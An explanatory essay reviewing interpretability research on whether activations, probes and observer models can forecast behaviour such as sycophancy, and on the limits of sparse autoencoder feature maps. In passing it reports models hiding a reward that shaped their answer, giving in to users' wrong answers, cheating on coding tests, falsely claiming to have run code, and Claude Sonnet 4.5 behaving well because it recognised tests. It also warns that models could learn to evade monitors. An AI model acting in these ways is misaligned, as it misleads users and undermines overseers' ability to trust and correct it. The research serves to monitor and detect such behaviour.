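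Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this idea in Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text for the token at the end of the reward rule, then used the resulting difference to steer the model at that token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with random vectors, which suggests that its representation of the reward influenced its answer. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model. The experiment also used a different model and a much simpler task, so it doesn't establish why Mythos Preview added the line about macros.

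## Whether features can forecast what a model will do

In the CHIVE test, internal readings did not help anyone forecast how a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's replies. People who oversee a model also need other forecasts, each of which requires its own comparison. They may want to know whether a reply that has just begun will end in flattery, how the model will treat a new kind of request, whether the next round of training will make it more sycophantic, or whether the model can predict its own behaviour.

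| Forecast | Internal reading | What it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of a reply | activations on the prompt and the reply so far | someone who reads the same text |
| Replies to a new kind of input | activations on familiar inputs | knowledge of the model's training and its familiar behaviour |
| The effect of further training | activations on the new training data | someone who reads that data |
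| The model's forecast of itself | anything the model can use from its own activations | another model with the same transcript and the same practice |

### While the model is writing

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor time to step in. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) looked for the sentence in this reasoning that commits a model to a user's mistake. They used science exam questions that a model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. The user first chatted about something personal, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

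For each sentence, the researchers had the model finish its reply 20 times from the text before the sentence and 20 times from the text that included it:

importance = share of correct answers without the sentence − share with it

If 16 of 20 replies are correct without the sentence and 5 of 20 with it, its importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 counts as a sycophantic anchor. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed her grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation were the most common events where tectonic plates meet. The model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer.

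In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic replies contained at least one anchor, while only 13% of the correct replies contained a sentence that mattered as much for reaching the right answer. Anchors appeared most often 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning, so a monitor that recognized them could flag sycophancy early. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each kind of sentence, so guessing gives 50%.

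The probes were only 55% to 68% accurate at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, but 73% to 78% accurate at the end of the anchor. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The evidence for a build-up is good, but the conclusion about the prompt is less certain, because 68% is well above guessing and a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form. The accuracy at the anchor is also less useful for forecasting, since by then the model may have written that it is leaning towards the user's answer.

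The researchers also predicted how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's answer at the end of each sentence, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the tsunami conversation, this measure fell from 5.4 to −2.4 within one sentence, or from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it. A small neural network given the activations accounted for 48% to 74% of the variation in this measure (R²), and a linear regression accounted for 14% to 46%.

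The R² of 0.74 measures how well the network estimated the model's current leaning, which can still change before the final answer. The researchers measured that leaning directly by adding "the answer is" to the unfinished text and comparing the probabilities of the options. Anyone with access to the activations could do the same and would not need the estimate.

In an earlier version of the paper, Duszenko compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words in each sentence. The comparison covers the detection of anchors, here with an importance of at least 0.2, and not the R² figures:

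| Model | Activations | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The activations did clearly better than word frequencies in one model and clearly worse in another. With the stricter threshold of 0.5, they were ahead by 3 to 5 percentage points in the two Qwen models. Falcon has a different architecture, and Duszenko suggests that it keeps the relevant information in components the probes did not read. A classifier that uses word frequencies is also a weak baseline. A capable language model that read the whole conversation would probably notice that the village had nothing to do with the question.

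Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to detect cases in which a model agrees with a claim that it represents as false. They trained a probe on SAE features to distinguish true claims from false ones when no user was pressing the model. For each question they then computed

H = T − F

T is the probe's score for the true answer in a neutral prompt, and F is its average score over the explanation the model writes after a user insists on a wrong answer. The researchers first put both scores on the same scale. A large H means that the explanation scores as less truthful than the true answer did in the neutral prompt.

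The Hypocrisy Gap detected sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.73 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen's interval ran from 0.49 to 0.61, so its result may be no better than guessing. The comparison score, which measured the model's preference before replying between declaring the user correct or incorrect, had AUROCs of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.45. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank cases backwards, and reversing the comparison score in Qwen would give 0.55, the same as the Hypocrisy Gap.

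The Hypocrisy Gap also can't forecast a reply, because computing it requires the finished explanation, and by then the model's answer is already visible. The researchers made the model end each reply with a line stating whether the user was correct and used that line to decide which replies were sycophantic, so someone who simply read the line would have had an AUROC of 1.

### What a weak detector means in use

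Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are sycophantic, and a detector catches 70 of them but also flags 35% of the other replies. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74, which is about the same as the Hypocrisy Gap's in Gemma.

There are 9,900 ordinary replies, so the detector raises 0.35 × 9,900 = 3,465 false alarms. Only 70 of its 3,535 flags, about 2%, are correct. Checking them all would turn up 70 sycophantic replies, compared with about 35 in the same number of randomly chosen replies. The detector roughly halves the number of replies someone has to read to find each sycophantic one, but a single flag is almost no reason to block a reply. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 35% to 0.7%.

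If 9% of replies were sycophantic, as in Anthropic's count, the same detector would be right in about 17% of its flags.

### On a new kind of input

If every user in a model's training conversations were right, the model could learn either to agree with users or to give correct answers, and nobody could tell which from its replies until a user made a mistake. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a small version of this problem using brackets.

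Researchers trained 270 tiny models to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training strings: accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or if its brackets are properly nested. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. Every model learned to sort such strings almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not nested. Some models accepted them and others rejected them.

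Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each model would follow on the new strings by examining its attention heads on familiar strings only. In some models, a head distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. A string with any such position is not properly nested, so a model would need to track these positions to apply the nesting rule. Models with such a head usually followed that rule on the new strings. This was true among both two-layer and three-layer models, and using the attention patterns gave better predictions than using the training settings alone.

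The researchers found the same with 79 language models that turned statements into questions. For "The unicorn that can wait will move", a model has to bring "will" to the front, although "can" comes first. In the training examples, the correct verb to bring forward was always the first one, so a model could have learned to pick either the first verb or the main clause's verb. Models with an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's verb in familiar sentences usually chose the right verb in the new ones.

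Researchers could test features in the same way, although an attention pattern isn't a direction in activation space. The study is good evidence that internal structure can predict behaviour a model has not yet shown. It also shows that behaviour on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to behaviour on new ones. Some of the simplest models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using this rule on the training strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

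The structures that predicted a rule did not always help the model follow it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This made models with one type of bracket-tracking head follow the nesting rule less often, but it made models with another type follow the rule more often. Heads of the second type were a sign that the model had learned the rule, even though they interfered with it on the new strings. In the language models, disabling the heads changed almost nothing.

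Ablation results from familiar strings also carried over poorly to new ones. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The researchers suggest that other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled head on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A quarter of the heads in the second group also switched to attending to the opposite positions on the new strings. A feature for sycophancy that seems unnecessary in ordinary chats could therefore still matter in an unusual one.

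The method needs many models. Li and colleagues could connect a head to a rule because they had trained hundreds of versions of a model and could check each one on the new strings. A company usually has a few versions of one large model and may not know which new inputs will matter. The researchers present their work as a proof of concept and note that single heads may matter less in larger models.

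### After further training

The best-known attempt to forecast the effects of training uses persona vectors, the difference-in-means vectors for character traits that Bohacek and colleagues used for comparison. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, introduced them, with vectors for sycophancy, evil and a tendency to make things up. The team fine-tuned two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on many datasets. Some datasets displayed one of these traits, and some contained other flaws, such as mistakes in mathematics.

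They then measured how far training had moved each model's activations along each trait's vector. This movement had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed that trait afterwards. Training that makes a model worse in one way often makes it worse in others, and movement along a different trait's vector had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.86, so the vectors are only partly specific to their traits.

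That correlation is not a forecast, because the researchers needed the trained model to measure the movement, and they could simply have asked this model some questions. They also devised a measure that uses only the original model:

ΔP = average over the dataset of (reading on the training reply − reading on the model's own reply)

If sycophancy readings average 3 on the training replies and 1 on the model's own replies to the same prompts, the difference, ΔP, is 2, and training should push the model towards sycophancy. ΔP also predicted which datasets would change a trait. To be useful, it has to predict better than someone who reads the dataset, and there is some evidence that it can. In real chat data, ΔP identified examples that increased a trait even after a language model had removed the ones it recognized as showing that trait. For instance, some requests for romantic role play had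 high sycophancy readings.

Training can also change how useful a reading is. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) covers one version trained to be more honest and another trained to answer questions about its own behaviour. The table gives the AUROC of three ways of detecting sycophancy in each version:

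| Method | Original model | Trained for honesty | Trained on questions about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0.697 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| An activation oracle | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.829 |

After honesty training, sycophancy became easier to detect from the text but no easier from the activations. After the model was trained on questions about itself, sycophancy became easier to detect from both. Each version of the model wrote its own replies, so the test cases differ, but the first result is a reason not to assume that text and activations change together. The researchers advise developers not to use internal reports of this kind as a reward, because the model could learn to evade them.

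### When a model predicts itself

A model computes far more than it writes, so it might be able to forecast its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the experiments from CHIVE. They trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about their own replies, such as whether Gemma's mistake about the random-number function would have changed if the parameters had been named differently. Qwen3-8B learned from experiments that Claude Opus had designed. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from experiments it had designed itself, so it could not have been copying a stronger model.

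After training, both models were better at predicting the results of experiments they had not seen, and they also improved on a test that was absent from their training. In that test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dilemma, or the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and the model had to predict whether it would have answered differently without this hint. On the new CHIVE experiments, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript, but did not clearly surpass it.

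Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the models were using privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that only the model itself can use. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. The training seems to have taught general facts about how each model behaves.

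The Qwen3.6-27B study reached a different conclusion. The researchers added an observer role to the usual user and assistant roles. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. It is the same network as the assistant, so it can use everything the assistant computed while reading and replying. The researchers first trained the observer on about 50,000 questions, half about what the assistant would do next and half about replies the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate.

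The researchers tested the observer on sycophancy, wrong answers to questions with a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tests, false claims to be human or to have run code, and numerical estimates that shifted because of irrelevant values. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for honesty, asked directly | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reads the transcript | 0.828 |
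| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two models are larger than Qwen and were trained on the same questions and answers, but had no access to its activations. The researchers take their poor scores as evidence that this access helped the observer, but the scores are too low for that to be the whole explanation. On the false claims about being human or running code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 by reading the transcript, while the two trained outsiders scored about 0.6. The text contained nearly everything they needed, so their training or the format of the questions must have suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison is fairer because each of their two models served as both insider and outsider, though both models were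 much smaller.

The observer's lead also depended on how it answered. The scores above come from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers without reasoning. When the observer and GLM-5.3 reasoned before stating a probability, they scored almost the same, 0.823 and 0.822. The observer was still clearly better on sycophancy but worse on the questions with a harmful purpose.

Most of these questions were asked after the reply, so the scores mainly measure detection. In a separate test, the methods were given only the user's message and had to answer 489 multiple-choice questions about the upcoming reply, such as how it would begin. The activation oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63%, the assistant itself 58% and GLM-5.3 48%. This is the best evidence here that reading activations can improve a forecast made before the model replies.

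This result does not contradict the failure of the same kind of tool in the CHIVE test, which involved predicting the model's reply to a different prompt. But the oracle's training had included predicting replies, which gave it an advantage over GLM-5.3. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained to predict replies from the text alone.

### Better predictions without a feature map

Neither the oracle nor the observer provides a list of features that explains its success. The observer was trained to give correct answers, and it could reach them by combining thousands of numbers in ways that have no name. An SAE or NLA first turns what it finds into labels or sentences, which loses anything the words don't capture. The observer may also have learned general patterns, such as that the assistant usually gives in on moral dilemmas, and answered without using anything specific to the case.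 The researchers leave open whether it introspects or just models the assistant's behaviour, and they did not score its free-form answers.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models both to predict the effects of edits and to explain them. The models' yes-or-no predictions improved consistently, but training them to write explanations had mixed results. On new conversations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

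Researchers could still use an accurate observer to look for features. They could ablate a candidate feature for sycophancy only while the observer answers, leaving the assistant's reply unchanged. If the observer then stopped recognizing sycophantic replies but still recognized cheating and false claims, its predictions would depend partly on that feature. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the assistant used the same feature when it wrote the reply.

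## Why a full list of features would not by itself predict behaviour

The observer forecast the assistant's behaviour without a list of features. Many people hope for the reverse: that a good enough feature map would let researchers predict what a model will write. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The map is complete, so it includes everything that affects the output.
2. Its labels are right.
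3. A feature has the same effect in every context.
4. Researchers know how the effects of several features combine.
5. They know what inputs the model will receive.

If all five were true, a forecaster could predict the output by looking up the effects of the active features and combining them. Better tools might complete the list of features or correct its labels, but the list would still not include the messages that people will send the model next year.

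### What the map leaves out

An SAE's features describe only its reconstruction of an activation, but the model's later layers also use the remainder. In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the remainder accounted for as much as 35% of the variance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company found over 30 million features in that model, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

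The missing concepts are more likely to be rare, because leaving out a concept raises the average reconstruction error in proportion to how often the concept occurs. If two concepts are equally strong, omitting one that occurs on one token in 100,000 adds 10,000 times less error than omitting one that occurs on one token in ten. Yet a rare concept could matter a lot for safety, for example if it is active only when an agent has found a way to cheat.

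*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an SAE can miss. It used artificial activations so the true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. The researchers also gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and number of active features.

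All four types of SAE tested accounted for about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another type closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions in that case, even though it accounted for about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

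Korznikov and colleagues expect features to be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features tend to occur together and their artificial ones were independent. But the artificial test was harder in one respect, because its features interfered with each other more. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models.

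Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random. In the mildest version, training could adjust each feature's direction only while its cosine with a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The paper's main comparison shows little difference between ordinary SAEs and these baselines:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random baseline |
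|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This doesn't mean that ordinary SAEs find only random features. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder could learn as usual. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Training evidently helps, but an SAE can do well on the usual tests without finding the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

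### Whether the missing part matters

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported evidence that the remainder is not only noise, so an incomplete map may not be good enough. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used prompt sources and disguises that were not used in training.

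An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse. A probe that combined about 20 features fit the training prompts but was less reliable on the new ones. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do better on new prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

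Samuel Marks objected that this doesn't test whether an SAE's features are complete. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few features might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the test data. The feature could then detect harm as people define it poorly, but still predict the model's behaviour well. That participant thought a failure to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse, would be stronger evidence against SAEs.

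Both objections are reasonable, but another DeepMind experiment largely avoids them. The researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's full reconstruction instead of on a few features. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on new ones. Further training of the SAE on chats reduced the gap on new kinds of prompt to 0.039. A complete set of features would have left no gap, so the SAE had dropped some information about harmful requests, though this was hard to notice on familiar kinds of prompt.

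The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and other flaws, which probably made the ordinary probe more reliable too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. DeepMind's team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but keep using SAEs to explore puzzling failures.

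A full list of features could still have wrong labels, as with the "coffee" feature that responded to coffins, and average scores for label quality can hide the problem. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few others account for nearly all of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, even though those few might be impossible to label. They therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. Even from an accurate label, a forecaster can't tell how the feature affects the output.

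### One feature with many effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether each feature has a single effect that researchers could add to a complete and correctly labelled list. They used three sparse autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction, measured how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and compared these changes across up to 64 prompts on which the feature was active.

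They studied two kinds of feature. Some helped the model recall facts, specifically which country a city is in. Others were active when the model carried out an operation on the text in front of it, such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. The table combines the results for the three SAEs and counts a feature again for each task it belongs to:

| How the effect varied between prompts | Features for facts | Features for operations |
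|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few shared directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite directions or distinct groups | 26 | 0 |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern identified | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 0.2% of the features for facts had one stable effect. This figure is hard to interpret because the method assigned many features neither a simple pattern nor a diffuse one. Leaving those features out raises the share to only 0.5%. The selection may also have included many features that matter little on their own, and small effects could be harder to characterize. For one SAE, the selection included 12,900 features for a single type of fact.

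The features for operations had less regular effects, but they clearly mattered. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words in a list and give the label that earlier examples had attached to them. Removing nine features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A feature can be important without having a fixed effect, because what an operation does depends on its input. A feature for copying should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another. Similarly, the early attention heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama could favour "Sydney" in one conversation and "hydrogen" in another.

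The results count against a map that lists one fixed effect on the output for each feature, but they don't rule out a map that lists the operation each feature performs. For example, "copies the word that came next last time" describes what a feature does whether the word is "apple", "car" or any other. To predict the output from that description, a forecaster would also have to know the prompt. Hoang and colleagues studied only effects on the next token, in one layer of a small model, so it is unclear whether effects on a whole reply would be more or less stable.

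### How features combine

Features can also change each other's effects. Suppose p is 1 when the user has stated an opinion and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 when the user has asked for harsh criticism and 0 otherwise. Let the strength of the model's flattery be

s = max(0, 2p − 3c)

The value of s is 2 when only the opinion is present and 0 when only the request for criticism is present. Someone who tested each feature separately and added the results would predict 2 for a user who gives an opinion and asks for criticism, but the formula gives 0.

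To find such cases by brute force, researchers would have to test features in combination. A map with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, which form about 578 trillion pairs.

These totals make the difficulty look somewhat greater than it is. Fewer than 300 of that SAE's features were active on an average token, which makes at most about 45,000 pairs at a time, and most pairs probably interact very little. But researchers don't know in advance which pairs matter.

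Testing features one at a time can also make all of them look unimportant. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image classifier, reports that suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the network's answer. The network may have relied on many features together, or on information that the eight did not contain.

In one sense, researchers already know the exact rule for combining features, because a model's weights specify every step from an activation to an output. Anyone with the weights can run the model and see what it does without using a list of its features. The list would add something if it allowed a shorter calculation or let one prediction cover many inputs. Attribution graphs provide a shorter account, but only for one output at a time.

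Prediction would be easier if a small set of widely shared features accounted for most of the behaviour, since 100 features have only 4,950 pairs to test. Hoang and colleagues found that, in one SAE, four of the five features for copying were also among the nine for the trigger-word task. But nearly all the features for operations that showed any pattern had diffuse effects. This makes sense because a feature that helps with many tasks has to affect different words in each. A forecaster working with a small shared set would therefore have to pay even more attention to context.

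### Inputs that don't exist yet

Even perfect knowledge of how a model processes a prompt would not be enough to predict its exact reply. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If the most likely token had a probability of 99% at every step, the chance of getting all the most likely tokens in a 500-token reply would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

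Overseers rarely need to predict a reply's exact words, but chance also limits broader forecasts, such as whether the reply will flatter the user. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of its replies to a certain prompt. The best guess for any single reply is that it won't flatter the user, and that guess will be wrong 30% of the time. A forecast for many replies can be much more accurate. Out of 1,000 replies, about 300 should contain flattery, and the actual number will usually be within 30 of that.

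Always choosing the most likely token would remove this randomness, but the model's future inputs would still be unknown. An agent that uses tools receives new input after every action, such as test results, file contents and web pages written by other people. If each of 20 tool calls can return any of three results that matter, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. A perfect map of the model's features might show what the agent would do in each sequence, but not which sequence will occur.

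Small errors add up over a long session. If a forecaster has a 98% chance of predicting each of an agent's steps correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is only 36%. In practice, one wrong forecast can cause others. For example, if the agent opens a different file from the one predicted, forecasts of its next steps may be based on the wrong file.

Many useful predictions don't depend on knowing the exact input. For example, "If no solution can pass the tests, this agent will rewrite them" covers a whole class of situations, as did Li and colleagues' forecasts for their bracket-sorting models. The fifth premise can be weaker for such predictions, because researchers only need to know what kind of input is coming. But they also need to know how the features behave across the whole class, including on inputs unlike any they have studied.

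### What interpretability should aim at

A feature map that covers only some dangerous concepts can still provide useful warnings, as long as they are right often enough to justify a closer look. Predicting that a model will not do something is harder, because the absence of a warning must then be evidence that it won't. Researchers who disagree about interpretability often disagree about whether it should provide warnings or also rule out behaviour.

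Amodei argues that developers grow models more than they build them, and so can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Ordinary testing is unreliable when the fault is deception, much as one can't identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. With better interpretability, he writes, developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and set limits on a model's possible errors. Both goals require developers to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, and therefore to have a nearly complete list of features whose effects are known.

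His main proposal is less demanding. He wants a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025, he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic was aiming for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a scan only has to give warnings, provided that someone investigates them. But a company that released a model because its scan was clean would be relying on the scan not to have missed anything serious.

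Amodei himself recognizes that a list is not enough, asking "So what?" if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model. He points to the auditing game as a first step towards practical use. The game was good evidence that features can provide useful leads, but SAEs had disappointing results in AuditBench, far short of a scan that reliably finds most problems.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of this work have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed assumption underlying the field. The later findings on context and combination support their pessimism. If the effect of each part depends on thousands of others, a catalogue of parts could keep growing without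 making the model's behaviour much more predictable.

Still, the experiments on planned rhymes and safety refusals connect internal parts of a model to its behaviour, though their results are narrow, so it goes too far to claim that the field has provided no insight into behaviour. The criticism also has less force when a model's internals are used only to give warnings. DeepMind's probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly without any account of how the model recognizes them. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that such a probe is just a good classifier, and Marks, who defends interpretability, agrees that a probe used only to classify shouldn't count as an interpretability method.

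Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has come to agree in part with the critics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models almost completely. Instead, it chooses a measurable task related to a safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probes. The team changed its approach partly because of its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how much a smaller error helped in practice.

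Nanda's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full list of features or a prediction based on features, because they could observe what the model did after the change. They did need the direction to have the intended effect in those tests. The 8% figure does not predict the rate in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only some of the awareness and may have had other effects.

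Nanda does not expect this approach to provide guarantees. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview with him for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda describes himself as a convert to probes and calls for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a model is safe. Such a portfolio relies mainly on warnings and works best if its methods fail in different ways, since five probes that all miss the same rare situation would be little better than one.

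A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, apparently by Hendrycks, thanks Nanda for changing course publicly and says the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter worries that the team is giving up too much. They argue that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful, so researchers who work only on measurable tasks may never find a deeper theory. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

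The lack of a deeper theory is most worrying for anyone who wants to rule out a behaviour, because success on today's tasks can't show that a future model will never behave that way. Such a theory might let them rule it out, perhaps by identifying a few properties that determine behaviour across many inputs. Nobody has yet found such properties for a large language model, and a longer list of features would not necessarily reveal them.
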